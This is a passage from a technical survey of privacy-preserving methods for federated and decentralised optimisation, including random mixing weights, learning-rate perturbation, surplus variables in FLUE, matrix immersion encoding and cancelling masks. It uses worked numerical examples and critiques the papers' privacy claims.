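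An invented example shows what this hides. The three clients in a line again hold 3, 12 and 6, and client 1 is curious. In the first round, client 2 sends 4 to client 1 and receives 1, and sends 6 to client 3 and receives 2. Client 2 then holds 12 + 1 + 2 − 4 − 6 = 5, and client 3 holds 6 + 6 − 2 = 10.

Suppose instead that client 2 had started with 112 and client 3 with −94. Client 2 could still have sent 4 to client 1, using a weight of 1/28. If it had also sent 106 to client 3 and received the same 1 and 2, clients 2 and 3 would again hold 5 and 10. Client 1 would see the same messages in this round and every later one. The same method works for any other starting value, so client 1 can't infer even a range for client 2's number from the messages alone.

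Cheng and colleagues define privacy this way. They call the scheme private if the set of all starting values consistent with what the adversary has seen is infinitely wide. The alternative history above needs a negative weight, because client 3 has to turn −94 into a message of 2.

A client is protected only if at least one of its neighbours isn't colluding with the adversary. If clients 1 and 3 pool their messages, they know everything that client 2 sent and received. Once ordinary push-sum begins, they can also work out client 2's current value and calculate backwards to its starting value of 12.

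An eavesdropper on every link could do the same calculation for every client. Cheng and colleagues therefore multiply each client's net exchange in the early rounds by an extra number, which all the clients know but the eavesdropper does not. They call this requirement "extremely stringent in practice" and suggest protecting the number with encryption or obfuscation. But clients that can share such a secret could usually encrypt their links as well, which would stop the eavesdropper without random weights.

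In a test of the scheme, two colluding clients tried to infer a third client's value over 200 rounds. They had 600 equations in 805 unknowns, and their 1,000 least-squares estimates missed the true value. The proof is stronger evidence than this count, since a system with fewer equations than unknowns can still determine some of the unknowns.

Exact convergence is less reassuring in practice than in theory. The simulated clients reached the right average, but accuracy was worse when the random phase was longer. Clients drew weights between −100 and 100, and the extra factor was typically about 3, so a single round could multiply values by several hundred. The guaranteed convergence is also extremely slow. For the paper's five-client network, with a minimum later weight of 0.01, the error bound takes about 280 million rounds to halve (calculated from the paper's formula, not a published figure).

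### Early randomness in training

*Dynamics based Privacy Preservation in Decentralized Optimization* (Gao, Wang and Nedić, 2022) applies early randomness to training. It starts from gradient tracking, in which each client keeps a model $x_i$ and a second list $y_i$ that estimates the overall gradient. Each client averages its $y_i$ with its neighbours' and adds the change in its own gradient since the last round. This allows a constant step size, with which the error shrinks roughly geometrically.

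With fixed weights, some of these algorithms reveal the gradient almost at once. In one, each client's first tracking message is its gradient divided by one more than the number of clients it sends to, so a neighbour who knows that number can recover the gradient exactly. The client's next message contains the model at which it computed that gradient.

In the first $K$ rounds of Gao and colleagues' version, clients draw a separate weight and step size for each entry from distributions that cover all real numbers, such as the normal distribution. The weights each client uses to divide its tracking information must still sum to one, which the client can ensure by setting its own share last. This keeps the sum of the $y_i$ equal to the sum of the clients' gradients throughout. After $K$ rounds, the clients' models are scrambled but this sum is still correct, and the ordinary algorithm can converge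 from any starting point.

Gao and colleagues prove this for a sufficiently small step size when every client's loss is smooth and convex and the overall loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount). Their privacy result needs only one random round. More rounds also protect intermediate values but delay convergence. In simulations with $K = 3$, the clients started converging at the fourth iteration.

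Gao and colleagues define privacy as non-identifiability, which means the adversary can't distinguish a client's gradient function $\nabla f_i$ from $\nabla f_i + \delta$ for any constant list of numbers $\delta$. The proof constructs an alternative history like the one for averaging. It adds $\delta$ to the client's gradient, subtracts it from an honest neighbour's, and finds early weights that leave the adversary's messages unchanged. A client is safe from colluding adversaries if at least one of its neighbours is outside the group. If all its neighbours collude, they can recover its gradient at the final model. Against an eavesdropper on every link, Gao and colleagues propose adding partially homomorphic encryption, which gives up some of the original advantage.

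The paper describes its definition as protecting the whole gradient function, but the definition covers only a constant shift, which doesn't affect how the gradient changes from one model to the next. The paper's description of what an adversary knows implies that these changes leak, although the paper doesn't state this. After round $K$, the adversary knows all weights and step sizes. A neighbour receives the client's model, its scaled tracking list, and a mixture of that list and the latest change in its gradient. The neighbour can therefore subtract the tracking part and obtain the change exactly.

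How much this matters depends on the task. In the paper's first simulation, clients agree on a meeting point without revealing their positions $p_i$. The gradient is $x - p_i$, so its changes reveal nothing about the position. But in a least-squares problem, the changes contain information about the client's measurement matrix, and the constant shift hides only the part of the gradient that depends on the measured values.

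Side information weakens non-identifiability further. Gao and colleagues show that if the adversary already knows that one client's position lies in some range, it can't narrow the range by running the algorithm. But the alternative history also changes a neighbour's position, so the argument can fail if the adversary knows a range for everyone. In the averaging example, suppose client 1 knows that all values lie between 0 and 12. It learns that the mean is 7, so the total is 21, and subtracting its own 3 leaves 18 for the other two clients. Client 3 holds at most 12, so client 2 must hold at least 6. Any method that returns the exact average has this weakness, however well it hides the messages.

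Non-identifiability also treats all possible values alike. An adversary who knows the distribution of the weights can judge that some starting values are much more likely than others. Conditional differential entropy accounts for these probabilities, but it requires an assumption about how gradients are distributed.

### Random learning rates with a server

The same idea works in ordinary federated learning, where the server needs the step size, or learning rate, to recover a client's gradient from its updated model. In *Enhancing Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning via Learning Rate Perturbation*, Wan, Du and colleagues (2023) have each client draw a new rate for every local step, uniformly between 0 and twice the intended rate $\eta$, so the server no longer knows the rate.

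Their convergence theorem covers smooth, strongly convex losses and partial participation. The gap to the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps, even if clients hold very different data. A uniform draw between 0 and $2\eta$ has a variance of $\eta^2/3$, which adds a $G^2/3$ term to the error bound for each client, where $G$ is an upper limit on the size of its gradients. The randomness increases the bound but doesn't change the $1/T$ rate.

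Wan and colleagues tested how randomising the learning rates affects accuracy with two clients, one holding images of two MNIST digits and the other images of the remaining eight. They tried nine combinations of average learning rates on three kinds of model. Across these 27 comparisons, randomising the rates never lowered accuracy by more than 0.64 percentage points and sometimes raised it slightly.

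The average step sizes mattered much more. Without randomisation, a convolutional network reached 94.2% when the client with eight digits took steps four times as large as the other's, but only 86.0% when the roles were reversed. This illustrates why Wang and Poor require clients' average step sizes to be nearly equal, but it also suggests that unequal averages can help. Wan and colleagues used this idea in an adaptive version, in which clients with more classes of data use larger average step sizes. The clients need to know the average number of classes without revealing their own, so they compute it by adding pairwise random numbers that cancel in the sum. This requires a cryptographic key exchange.

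Wan and colleagues report that against an attack that uses an image generator, the basic defence outperformed five others on five measures of image quality, with an accuracy loss below 0.5%. However, each client draws only one number per local step and applies it to the whole model, so a single step preserves the ratios between the gradient's entries, as Wang and Poor's shares do. With several local steps, the server receives a sum of gradients with unknown weights, which is harder to undo.

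### More recent directions

Two more recent papers also seek privacy from randomness that is already part of the algorithm or improves it, but they measure it by differential privacy. In *Decentralized Optimization with Amplified Privacy via Efficient Communication* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), randomly activated clients send only parts of their messages. This saves communication and reduces the noise needed for a given level of differential privacy, but the method still needs some noise.

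*Differentially Private Distributed Optimization via the Intrinsic Randomness of Zeroth-Order Estimators* (2026) is closer to Wang and Poor's original aim. Each client estimates its gradient by evaluating its loss at two points on opposite sides of its current model, along a random direction. The paper aims to derive a differential-privacy guarantee from the randomness of these directions, which the method needs anyway.

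## The case for surplus variables, coded gradients and secret matrices

Other designers hide an update behind extra variables or a change of coordinates. A client may add a running correction, called a surplus, that only it can compute. It may instead multiply its gradient by coefficients from an encoding matrix, or train a larger, scrambled version of the model that only the holder of a secret matrix can unscramble.

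### Surpluses began as a repair for averaging

Surplus variables come from research on averaging over directed networks, where a client may receive messages from a neighbour but be unable to send any back. Clients in these networks often can't arrange doubly stochastic weights. With row-stochastic weights the total drifts, as it did from 21 to 23.5 when the three clients in a line took plain means.

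Cai and Ishii (2012), in *Average Consensus on General Strongly Connected Digraphs*, fix this by giving each client a second number, its surplus, which starts at zero and tracks how averaging changes the client's value. In the example, client 1's value rises from 3 to 7.5, so its surplus falls to −4.5. The surpluses of clients 2 and 3 become 5 and −3. The values now total 23.5 and the surpluses total −2.5, so their combined sum is still 21.

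In later rounds, the clients feed the surpluses back a little at a time. With $x$ for the values and $s$ for the surpluses, the rule is

$$x^{t+1} = W x^t + \varepsilon s^t, \qquad s^{t+1} = (x^t - W x^t) + D s^t - \varepsilon s^t$$

Here $W$ is the row-stochastic mixing matrix, $D$ is a column-stochastic matrix by which clients pass surpluses to each other, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Adding the two equations shows that the sum of all values and surpluses stays constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and surpluses split equally, the three clients' values converge to 7 and their surpluses to zero (calculated for this example).

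Cai and Ishii proved that surpluses produce the right average on any network in which every client can reach every other along the links. A year later, *Average Consensus on Arbitrary Strongly Connected Digraphs with Time-Varying Topologies* (Cai and Ishii, 2013) extended the result to networks whose links change. Such a network may be disconnected at any one moment, as long as the links that appear over time jointly connect all the clients.

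This scheme was not meant to hide anything. A client sends its neighbour both its value and its surplus, so client 2's first message contains its starting value of 12.

### Coding the gradients in FLUE

*FLUE* (Atallah, 2024) uses surpluses differently. In this federated algorithm, clients send a server a mixture of a scaled copy of the model, a surplus term and a coded gradient, which Atallah calls a proxy, instead of sending gradients or models directly. Gradient coding is an older technique for coping with slow machines, because it lets a server reconstruct the total gradient from a subset of the replies.

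The server first creates an encoding matrix $B$ and sends it unencrypted to all clients in a group. Training then runs in cycles. In step $j$ of a cycle, client $i$ multiplies its gradient by the entry in row $j$ and column $i$. Three clients might receive this matrix (an invented example with one batch of data per client):

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 4 \\ 3 & 4 & 5 \\ 4 & 5 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

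In step 2, the clients multiply their gradients by 3, 4 and 5. That step alone would favour client 3's data, so they have to combine several steps to recover the plain sum of their gradients. Subtracting row 1 of $B$ from row 2 gives (1, 1, 1), so the decoding row (−1, 1, 0) undoes the coding. A decoding matrix $A$ consists of such rows, which makes $AB$ a matrix of ones.

Atallah requires $B$ to be singular, meaning that some of its rows are redundant. Here, row 1 minus twice row 2 plus row 3 is zero. A client can therefore add any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to a decoding row without changing the result, so (−2, 3, −1) works as well as (−1, 1, 0). FLUE's main secret is each client's choice of decoding rows, which the client shares with nobody.

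A matrix $B$ is usable only if (1, …, 1) is a combination of its rows. The paper says that any singular matrix will do, but some singular matrices fail this condition. For example, if the rows of $B$ are (1, 2) and (2, 4), every combination of them has a second entry twice the first, so no combination gives (1, 1).

### Descent, ascent and private mixing

Decoding rows often contain negative numbers, but the averaging theory behind FLUE requires nonnegative weights. FLUE solves this by running through $B$ twice in each cycle. The clients use their coded gradients to step downhill in the first half and uphill in the second, and they keep a separate copy of the model for every step. A client can then give an ascent copy a positive weight instead of giving the matching descent copy a negative one.

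For step 2 in the example, the row (−1, 1, 0) becomes a weight of 1/2 on the second descent copy and 1/2 on the first ascent copy. The row (−2, 3, −1) becomes 1/2 on the second descent copy, 1/3 on the first ascent copy and 1/6 on the third ascent copy. With either row, the coded steps combine into a step down the plain sum of the gradients.

Let $x_i^{(j)}$ be client $i$'s copy of the model for step $j$, $s_i^{(j)}$ the corresponding surplus, and $g_i$ the client's gradient at that copy. A descent step goes as follows.

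1. The client computes its proxy and sends it to the server:
$$p_i = \gamma_j\, x_i^{(j)} - \varepsilon \sum_\ell D^i_{j\ell}\, s_i^{(\ell)} - \eta\, B_{ji}\, g_i$$
2. The server averages the proxies it receives and broadcasts the result, $\bar p$.
3. The client adds its private mixture of other copies, and some of its surplus, to get its new model copy:
$$x_i^{(j)} \leftarrow \bar p + \sum_{\ell \ne j} A^i_{j\ell}\, x_i^{(\ell)} + \varepsilon\, s_i^{(j)}$$
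4. The client updates its surplus from the previous cycle's model copy and the matching broadcast $\bar p^{\,\text{old}}$:
$$s_i^{(j)} \leftarrow x_i^{(j)} - \bar p^{\,\text{old}} - \varepsilon\, s_i^{(j)} + \sum_\ell D^i_{j\ell}\, s_i^{(\ell)}$$

In these formulas, $A^i$ holds the client's decoding weights, converted to nonnegative numbers. The right-hand sides use values from the previous cycle, except for the new broadcast in step 3. An ascent step is the same except that the client adds the coded gradient.

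The server's broadcast is only part of a client's model. The server would need the client's stored copies and private weights to reconstruct the rest.

| Quantity | What it does | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding matrix $B$ | Multiplies the gradients | Server and all clients |
| Diagonal weight $\gamma_j$ | Scales the model copy in the proxy | All clients |
| Off-diagonal weights in $A^i$ | Mix the client's other copies | Client $i$ |
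| Surplus weights $D^i$ | Mix the client's surpluses | Client $i$ |
| Model copies and surpluses | Carry training from cycle to cycle | Client $i$ |
| Proxy $p_i$ | Carries the client's contribution | Client $i$ and the server |
| Average proxy $\bar p$ | Combines the contributions | Server and all clients |

An eavesdropper can also read $B$, the proxies and the averages, because FLUE sends them without encryption.

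The clients must agree on $\gamma_j$ because the server averages the scaled copies, and different scales would give some clients more influence. Agreement also restricts each client's private choice of decoding row. If the clients in the example agree on a weight of 1/6 for step 1, only the row (1, −3, 2) satisfies both conditions, so every client has to use it and knows that the others are using it too. They have more freedom at step 2, where both rows above give the required 1/2. To leave a choice at every step, $B$ generally needs more than one redundant row.

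### Surplus without added noise

Atallah calls the surpluses "surplus noise", but the update rule contains no noise term. A new surplus depends on the client's model, an earlier broadcast, the old surpluses, $\varepsilon$ and the private matrix $D^i$. If the client keeps $D^i$ fixed, the training history fully determines each new surplus.

A client can introduce some randomness through its private matrices. It may draw a new $D^i$ in each cycle, and it may choose its decoding weights at random, which affects the surplus indirectly through the model. But the columns of $D^i$ sum to one, so it only redistributes existing surpluses and can't change their total. If the surpluses start at zero, as they do in Cai and Ishii's method, the first proxies contain no surplus, whatever $D^i$ the client draws.

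The convergence theorem also limits the size of the surplus term. It requires

$$\varepsilon < \frac{(1-|\lambda|)^n}{(20+12n)^n\,(n+1)}$$

for $n$ clients, where $\lambda$ is one of the mixing system's eigenvalues and has a magnitude below one. With five clients, the limit is at most $5.1 \times 10^{-11}$ (calculated from the formula, not a published figure). Neural-network software commonly stores numbers with a relative precision of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. At that precision, rounding would erase the surplus term unless the surpluses were roughly a thousand times larger than the scaled model parameters. A larger $\varepsilon$ may work in practice, as 0.1 does in the averaging example, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

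The algorithm also doesn't match its proof in how it computes the surplus. In the proof, the surplus tracks the gap between a client's model copy and the full mixture of copies, which disappears when all copies agree. The clients' rule subtracts only the server's broadcast. If $\gamma_j$ is 1/2 and every copy equals 10, the broadcast is about 5, ignoring the surplus and gradient terms, so the rule computes a gap of 5 in every cycle even though the copies already agree. The surpluses would keep accumulating. This problem was found by checking the published equations and does not come from a published criticism. Subtracting the client's private mixture as well would probably fix the rule.

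### What supports FLUE's privacy claim

Atallah's argument for privacy rests on how much an attacker would have to work out. If each client reuses its decoding weights in every cycle, an observer has a long time to learn them, which Atallah acknowledges is a moderate privacy concern. If clients change the weights at random, Atallah calls learning them "an extremely tedious task". This judgement about effort is not backed by a bound on what the messages reveal or a count of the unknowns in them. The convergence proof for changing weights also requires each client to draw them from a finite set, so weights eventually repeat.

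The paper's five theorems are about convergence, and its simulations measure accuracy and agreement between clients rather than resistance to attack. Its informal claims about security conflict. According to the conclusion, sharing $B$ won't jeopardise security, but according to an appendix, a fixed $B$ combined with a fixed $\varepsilon$ makes it "relatively straightforward for eavesdroppers to compromise privacy". The danger grows near convergence, when the model barely changes and the same constant repeatedly multiplies the surplus. Atallah recommends varying $\varepsilon$. Varying $B$ might help too, but the proof requires $B$ to stay fixed.

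In the first set of experiments, clients solved least-squares problems together. Five clients shared 150 equations in 100 unknowns, and seven clients shared 70 equations in 40 unknowns. With fixed decoding weights and slowly shrinking steps, FLUE converged faster than ordinary decentralised gradient descent. Its advantage faded when the steps shrank faster or when the problem was less well conditioned (more sensitive to small errors). FLUE also performed worse with random decoding weights, which Atallah considers safest, than with fixed ones.

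The second experiment trained a neural network on MNIST, divided among 100 clients with 600 images each. Atallah concludes that FLUE can match or beat federated averaging if the coding suits the data. However, the clients used a special version of FLUE without surpluses, so their proxies contained only the scaled model copy and the coded gradient. The experiment therefore does not measure how surpluses affect neural network training.

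### Training inside a larger system

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via System Immersion and Random Matrix Encryption* (Hayati, Murguia and van de Wouw, 2022) takes its method from control theory. Immersion means embedding one system in a larger one so that every state of the small system corresponds to a state of the large one. In this scheme, the small system is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Clients run the larger system on encoded parameters, and the server decodes the result.

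Suppose the model $x$ has $n$ parameters and the encoded model $\tilde x$ has $m$, with $m$ larger than $n$. The server chooses matrices $G$, $M$ and $N$ such that $MG$ is the identity matrix and $MN$ is zero. In round $t$ it draws a random list of numbers $r^t$ and sends the clients

$$\tilde x = Gx + N r^t$$

Multiplying by $M$ removes the random part and returns $x$. A client updates the encoded model with

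$$\tilde x \leftarrow \tilde x - \eta\, G\, g(M\tilde x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the client's loss. This changes the encoded model by exactly $G$ times the ordinary step, so encoding affects neither the accuracy nor the speed of convergence, apart from rounding errors.

In an invented example, the server encodes a single parameter, 5, as two numbers. Let $M$ be the row (3, −2), $G$ the column (1, 1) and $N$ the column (2, 3), and let the random number be 4. The server sends (5 + 8, 5 + 12) = (13, 17), which decodes to 3 × 13 − 2 × 17 = 5. With a step size of 0.5, a client whose gradient is 2 updates the pair to (12, 16), which decodes to 4, and a client whose gradient is −2 updates it to (14, 18), which decodes to 6.

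The clients send these results to a third party, the aggregator, which averages them to (13, 17) and passes only the average to the server. The server decodes it to 5, the correct mean of 4 and 6. It then draws a new random number for the next broadcast.

The aggregator receives each client's message but has no key to decode it, while the server has the key but receives only the average. Neither can decode a client's model on its own, as long as the server doesn't also read the traffic to the aggregator. If the two collude, they can decode every client's model.

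### The clients need the key

The weak point is the client's update rule. A client needs $M$ to recover the real model from the encoded one and evaluate its loss, and it then needs $G$ to encode its step. Hayati and colleagues treat $M$ as the server's decryption key, but the server sends clients an optimiser written in terms of both matrices. They don't describe how a client could run it without learning $M$ and $G$.

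A client that reads another client's message can therefore decode it. In the example, the first client could intercept (14, 18) and compute 3 × 14 − 2 × 18 = 6. A client could also give the matrix to the aggregator, which could then read every model it receives. Hayati and colleagues assume that clients are honest but curious, so this is within the threat they set out to address.

They call the scheme "unconditionally secure" because its random keys are used only once, and compare it to the one-time pad, a cipher that hides a message perfectly if its key is random, never reused and at least as long as the message. But the server chooses $M$, $G$ and $N$ once and redraws only $r^t$. In their experiment, the encoded model had one more number than the original, so each round used a single new random number to protect 199,210 parameters. Shannon's condition, which they cite, requires the key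 to have at least as much uncertainty as the message.

The same random term appears in the server's broadcast and in every reply, so an eavesdropper can remove it by subtracting one from the other. In the example, (13, 17) minus (12, 16) is (1, 1), which is $G$ times the first client's step of 1. Without $G$ the eavesdropper doesn't know the step, but $G$ stays the same from round to round, so every observation involves the same unknown matrix.

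### A second key and a privacy guarantee for each number

In the 2022 scheme, the server sees the exact average model after every round, and a server can sometimes work out individual updates from several averages. *Immersion and Invariance-based Coding for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Hayati, Murguia and van de Wouw, 2024) therefore has the aggregator add its own encoding before passing the average on.

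A simple version replaces each number $v$ in the average with the pair $(v+\rho,\, v+2\rho)$, where the aggregator draws a new random $\rho$ for each number. The server can still remove its own encoding, because its matrix works on the first and second halves of the pairs separately. It then re-encodes the result and broadcasts it without learning the model. The clients know the aggregator's key, so they double the first half and subtract the second to recover $v$. If any client gives that key to the server, the extra protection disappears.

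The server may be able to recover the model without a client's help. The message sizes in the paper imply that the aggregator used two numbers for each model parameter, as in this example, so the server has a pair for every parameter after removing its own encoding. If it plots the pairs as points, the random numbers spread them along a direction with slope 2, and each point's distance from the line through the origin with that slope depends only on the parameter. With hundreds of thousands of points, the server could estimate the slope accurately and recover the model up to one overall scale factor. Larger random numbers would make the slope clearer. This is a calculation from the published equations, not a published attack, and it assumes that the random numbers are independent of the model and that the messages keep enough decimal places.

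The 2024 paper also claims differential privacy at "any desired level" with no loss of accuracy. Theorem 1 gives the conditions for Laplace noise, and Theorem 2 gives them for Gaussian noise. With the values chosen for the experiments, the Laplace version has a privacy parameter of $10^{-12}$ for local models, so changing one record alters the probability of any outcome by at most about one part in a trillion. Practical systems rarely come close to this, and they lose accuracy even with much weaker guarantees.

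But the guarantee covers each number of an encoded message separately, and only for one round. In the example, 13 and 17 each reveal almost nothing about the model on their own if the random number can vary widely, but together they give 5 exactly. The server relies on this to remove the noise. For an observer who knows $M$, the complete message has no useful differential privacy, because multiplying it by $M$ removes all the randomness. An observer without $M$ may learn less, but that protection comes from the secrecy of the matrix, not from the theorem.

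This also affects the comparison with a conventional scheme, which adds noise before aggregation and leaves it in the model. Hayati and colleagues ran that scheme with 50 clients and privacy parameters from 1 to 20 and found that stronger privacy substantially reduced accuracy, whereas their own method kept its accuracy at a parameter of $10^{-11}$. But one guarantee is for single numbers and the other is meant for whole updates, so the two parameters don't measure the same protection.

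### Accuracy and cost of the secret matrices

The accuracy claims have better support. In 2022, Hayati and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST with ten clients, and the encoded version reached almost the same accuracy and loss as ordinary federated learning. The 2024 experiments added Fashion-MNIST, two convolutional networks, and the Momentum and Adam optimisers. Accuracy was again almost the same, but neither paper tests an attack.

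Encoding added negligible training time for the smallest network but noticeably more for the convolutional ones. The 2024 method also doubles the size of the server's broadcasts, although the paper's comparison table lists no extra communication.

A full encoding matrix for the smallest network would have about 40 billion entries and take up roughly 159 gigabytes in single precision (calculated from the reported dimensions). The 2024 experiments ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so they probably used a matrix with a simpler structure. One clue is that the server's encoding added 201, 129 and 513 numbers to the three networks, exactly what one more unit in each network's final layer would add. If the encoding mixed parameters only within small blocks like these, an attacker would have far fewer secret coefficients to find than a full matrix contains.

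## The case for random masks that cancel in the sum

Secret factors and matrices make it hard to tell how much a message still reveals. Adding random numbers is easier to analyse. Cancelling masks are random numbers that add up to zero over all clients, so adding them to the messages keeps the total exact. Under certain conditions, the masked messages provably reveal nothing except that total.

### Three clients exchange masks

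*Information-Theoretic Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus* (Gupta, Katz and Chopra, 2018) uses cancelling masks for plain averaging. A 2012 proposal for sharing financial risk exposures needed a link between every pair of participants, and the paper extends it to networks with missing links.

In their example, three clients hold 4, 7 and 3, and each is linked to the other two. Everyone knows that no input exceeds 9, so the total is less than 30. The clients calculate modulo 30, so numbers wrap around to 0 at 30, like hours on a clock.

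1. Each client draws a random whole number from 0 to 29 for each neighbour and sends it over a private link.
2. The client adds up the numbers it received and subtracts the numbers it sent. The result, modulo 30, is its mask.
3. The client adds the mask to its input, again modulo 30.

| Client | Input | Received | Sent | Mask | Masked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 + 3 | 14 + 8 | −8, or 22 | 26 |
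| 2 | 7 | 14 + 5 | 11 + 17 | −9, or 21 | 28 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 + 17 | 3 + 5 | 17 | 20 |

The masked inputs add up to 74, which is 14 modulo 30, the correct total. Each random number cancels because one client adds it and another subtracts it. The clients can then average the masked inputs by any method, even one that reveals every masked input to everyone.

### Why wraparound hides an input perfectly

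If client 3 is curious, it can remove the random numbers it exchanged with clients 1 and 2, which turns client 1's 26 into 1 and client 2's 28 into 10. These add up to 11, so the values that clients 1 and 2 hold must also add up to 11.

Client 3 can't work out the other two inputs, because it doesn't know what clients 1 and 2 sent each other. Client 1 received 11 and sent 14, a net gain of −3, or 27 modulo 30. If the inputs had been 9 and 2 instead of 4 and 7, a net gain of 22 would have produced the same 1 and 10. All net gains from 0 to 29 are equally likely, so client 3 is exactly as likely to see 1 and 10 when the inputs are 9 and 2 as when they are 4 and 7.

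Gupta and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take any two lists of inputs, $s$ and $s'$, that give the colluding clients the same values and the honest clients the same total. A method is perfectly private if

$$\Pr(\text{view} \mid s) = \Pr(\text{view} \mid s')$$

where the view is everything the colluders hold or receive. This is stronger than the non-identifiability of Gao and colleagues, which requires alternative values to be possible but not equally probable. An adversary that already knows something about the inputs can combine it with the total, but the messages add nothing more, however much computing power it has.

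The proof for $n$ clients starts with $n-1$ links that join them all without forming a loop. The net exchange on each link is random and independent of the others, and each combination of exchanges gives a different list of masks. All $p^{n-1}$ lists that sum to zero modulo $p$ are therefore equally likely, and extra links don't change this.

The method also works for fractions. *Statistical Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus on Bounded Real Inputs* (Gupta, Katz and Chopra, 2019) uses random real numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part of each result. This also hides the inputs perfectly, so the guarantee depends on wraparound, not on whole numbers. Without wraparound, the net gain in the example would lie between −29 and 29. If client 3 were left with 38 for client 1, it would know that client 1 held 9.

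### Masks without wraparound

Wrapped numbers are meaningless until someone has the complete sum. That works for a server that adds up all the updates, but in decentralised training, clients take their next step from a partial average. With wrapped numbers, they would have to finish a whole round of averaging before every step, so designers of masks for decentralised optimisation use ordinary real numbers.

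Gade and Vaidya (2016), in *Private Learning on Networks*, have clients exchange random functions and add the differences to their losses. Each client then trains on a false loss, but the sum over all clients is still the true one. Gupta, Gade and colleagues (2020), in *Preserving Statistical Privacy in Distributed Optimization*, analyse a simple version in which the random functions are linear. Each client $i$ sends neighbour $j$ a list of numbers $r_{ij}$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and replaces its loss $h_i(x)$ with

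$$\tilde h_i(x) = h_i(x) + u_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = \sum_j (r_{ij} - r_{ji})$$

This shifts the client's gradient by the constant $u_i$. Let $A$ and $B$ be two tables of the clients' linear coefficients that differ only for honest clients and have the same total. Gupta and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{view}_A, \text{view}_B) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert A-B\rVert^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{4\sigma^2\mu}$$

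The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how easily an observer can tell two probability distributions apart, and is zero if they are identical. The number $\mu$ is the algebraic connectivity of the network of honest clients, which is larger when they have more links to each other. Larger masks and a denser network therefore both improve privacy.

In an example with two honest clients and one link, an observer has to choose between two equally likely possibilities. In the second, client 1's coefficient is 1 higher and client 2's is 1 lower than in the first. The observer can guess correctly 64% of the time with $\sigma = 1$ and 51% of the time with $\sigma = 10$, which is close to the 50% that perfect hiding would give.

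Masks of the same size protect a large model much less. If the two possibilities differ by 1 in each of 10,000 entries, the observer can combine the weak evidence from every entry and guess correctly 99.98% of the time, even with $\sigma = 10$. Clients can use larger masks, but very large ones cause rounding errors.

Linear masks also leave changes in the gradient visible, as the scheme of Gao and colleagues does. Gade and Vaidya show how much such changes can reveal in a test without masks. A curious client watched 300 iterations and fitted polynomials to the other clients' gradients. For a client with the loss $(x-2)^2 + (x-2)^4$, it recovered

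$$x^4 - 8x^3 + 25x^2 - 36x$$

and missed only the constant. A linear mask would have changed the −36 and left the other coefficients readable. If the observer knew that the loss had the form $(x-a)^2 + (x-a)^4$, it could work out from the −8 that $a$ is 2, and the mask would have protected nothing.

The theorem allows for this by assuming that the observer already knows the non-linear part of each loss and that the linear coefficients are independent. Gupta and colleagues extend the masks to higher powers for polynomial losses in one variable, but a neural network's loss doesn't have that form.

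### The honest clients must stay connected

A mask gives no protection against a client that helped to make it. Colluding clients can subtract every random number they exchanged, which leaves only the masks between honest clients. Those masks cancel within each connected group of honest clients, so the colluders learn each group's total.

The full guarantee therefore requires the honest clients to remain connected to one another after the colluders and their links are removed. In graph theory terms, the colluders must not form a vertex cut. To withstand any $t$ colluders, the network must be $(t+1)$-connected, meaning that removing any $t$ clients can't split it. Three clients in a line don't meet this condition even for $t = 1$, because the middle client takes part in every exchange and, if curious, can remove every mask. Adding a link between the two end clients lets the network withstand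 any one curious client.

In the 2018 paper, Gupta and colleagues illustrate a partial failure with a network of ten clients in which clients 3, 5 and 10 collude. Removing the colluders splits the network into three groups: clients 1 and 2, client 4, and clients 6 to 9. The colluders learn the total of each group's inputs. Client 4 is alone in its group because all its neighbours collude, so they learn its individual input.

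The paper also states that privacy is preserved for all honest clients if each has an honest neighbour. This is true only in a weaker sense, because the colluders can't compute any one input exactly, but a client in a group of two is hidden only by the other client's value. Even so, some earlier schemes with fading noise have a stricter requirement, an honest neighbour that itself has no curious neighbour.

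No network protects a client if all the others collude, since they can subtract their own inputs from the total. *Privacy of Agents' Costs in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Optimization* (2019) notes that the definition of privacy then guarantees nothing, because the honest clients' total is just the value of the only honest client.

The clients also have to encrypt their links while they exchange random numbers, because an eavesdropper who reads the exchange can remove all the masks. They can average the masked inputs over unencrypted links.

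### Hiding data in the optimiser's starting values

Li, Heusdens and Christensen (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization via Subspace Perturbation*, put the randomness inside the optimiser. They use methods that have no mixing weights and instead keep dual variables, auxiliary numbers on each link that push neighbours towards agreement. In one such method, the primal-dual method of multipliers, a client with private value $s_i$ and $d_i$ neighbours takes part in averaging by broadcasting

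$$x_i^{t+1} = \frac{s_i + \sum_j \left(c\,x_j^t \mp \lambda_{j|i}^t\right)}{1 + c\,d_i}$$

Here $c$ is a public constant and $\lambda_{j|i}$ is a dual variable on the link between clients $i$ and $j$. The sign depends on which client has the lower number.

If everything else starts at zero, the first message is $s_i/(1+c\,d_i)$, and anyone can undo the division to recover $s_i$. With two neighbours and $c = 1$, a client holding 12 sends 4. Li and colleagues instead have the clients draw the starting dual variables from a distribution with a large variance and send them to their neighbours once, over encrypted links. If these variables contribute −90, the same client sends (12 − 90)/3 = −26. After that, the clients broadcast only their $x_i$, because the neighbours can update the dual variables themselves.

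The result stays exact because the optimiser converges from any starting point. Part of the random start lies in a subspace, a set of directions in which the optimiser never corrects the dual variables. This noise persists but does not affect any $x_i$. Li and colleagues call their method subspace perturbation and attribute its privacy to this noise. They show that a random start puts noise in the subspace if the network has at least as many links as clients.

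Checking the published equations reveals a gap in this explanation, though this is not a published criticism. Noise that has no effect on any $x_i$ can't hide anything in messages that contain only $x_i$, so the rest of the random start must hide the data. When all clients update together, each starting value enters one client's message with one sign and, a round later, its neighbour's message with the opposite sign, so it works like a cancelling mask. That fits the limits Li and colleagues derive: a client needs at least one honest neighbour, and colluders still learn the total of each connected group of honest clients.

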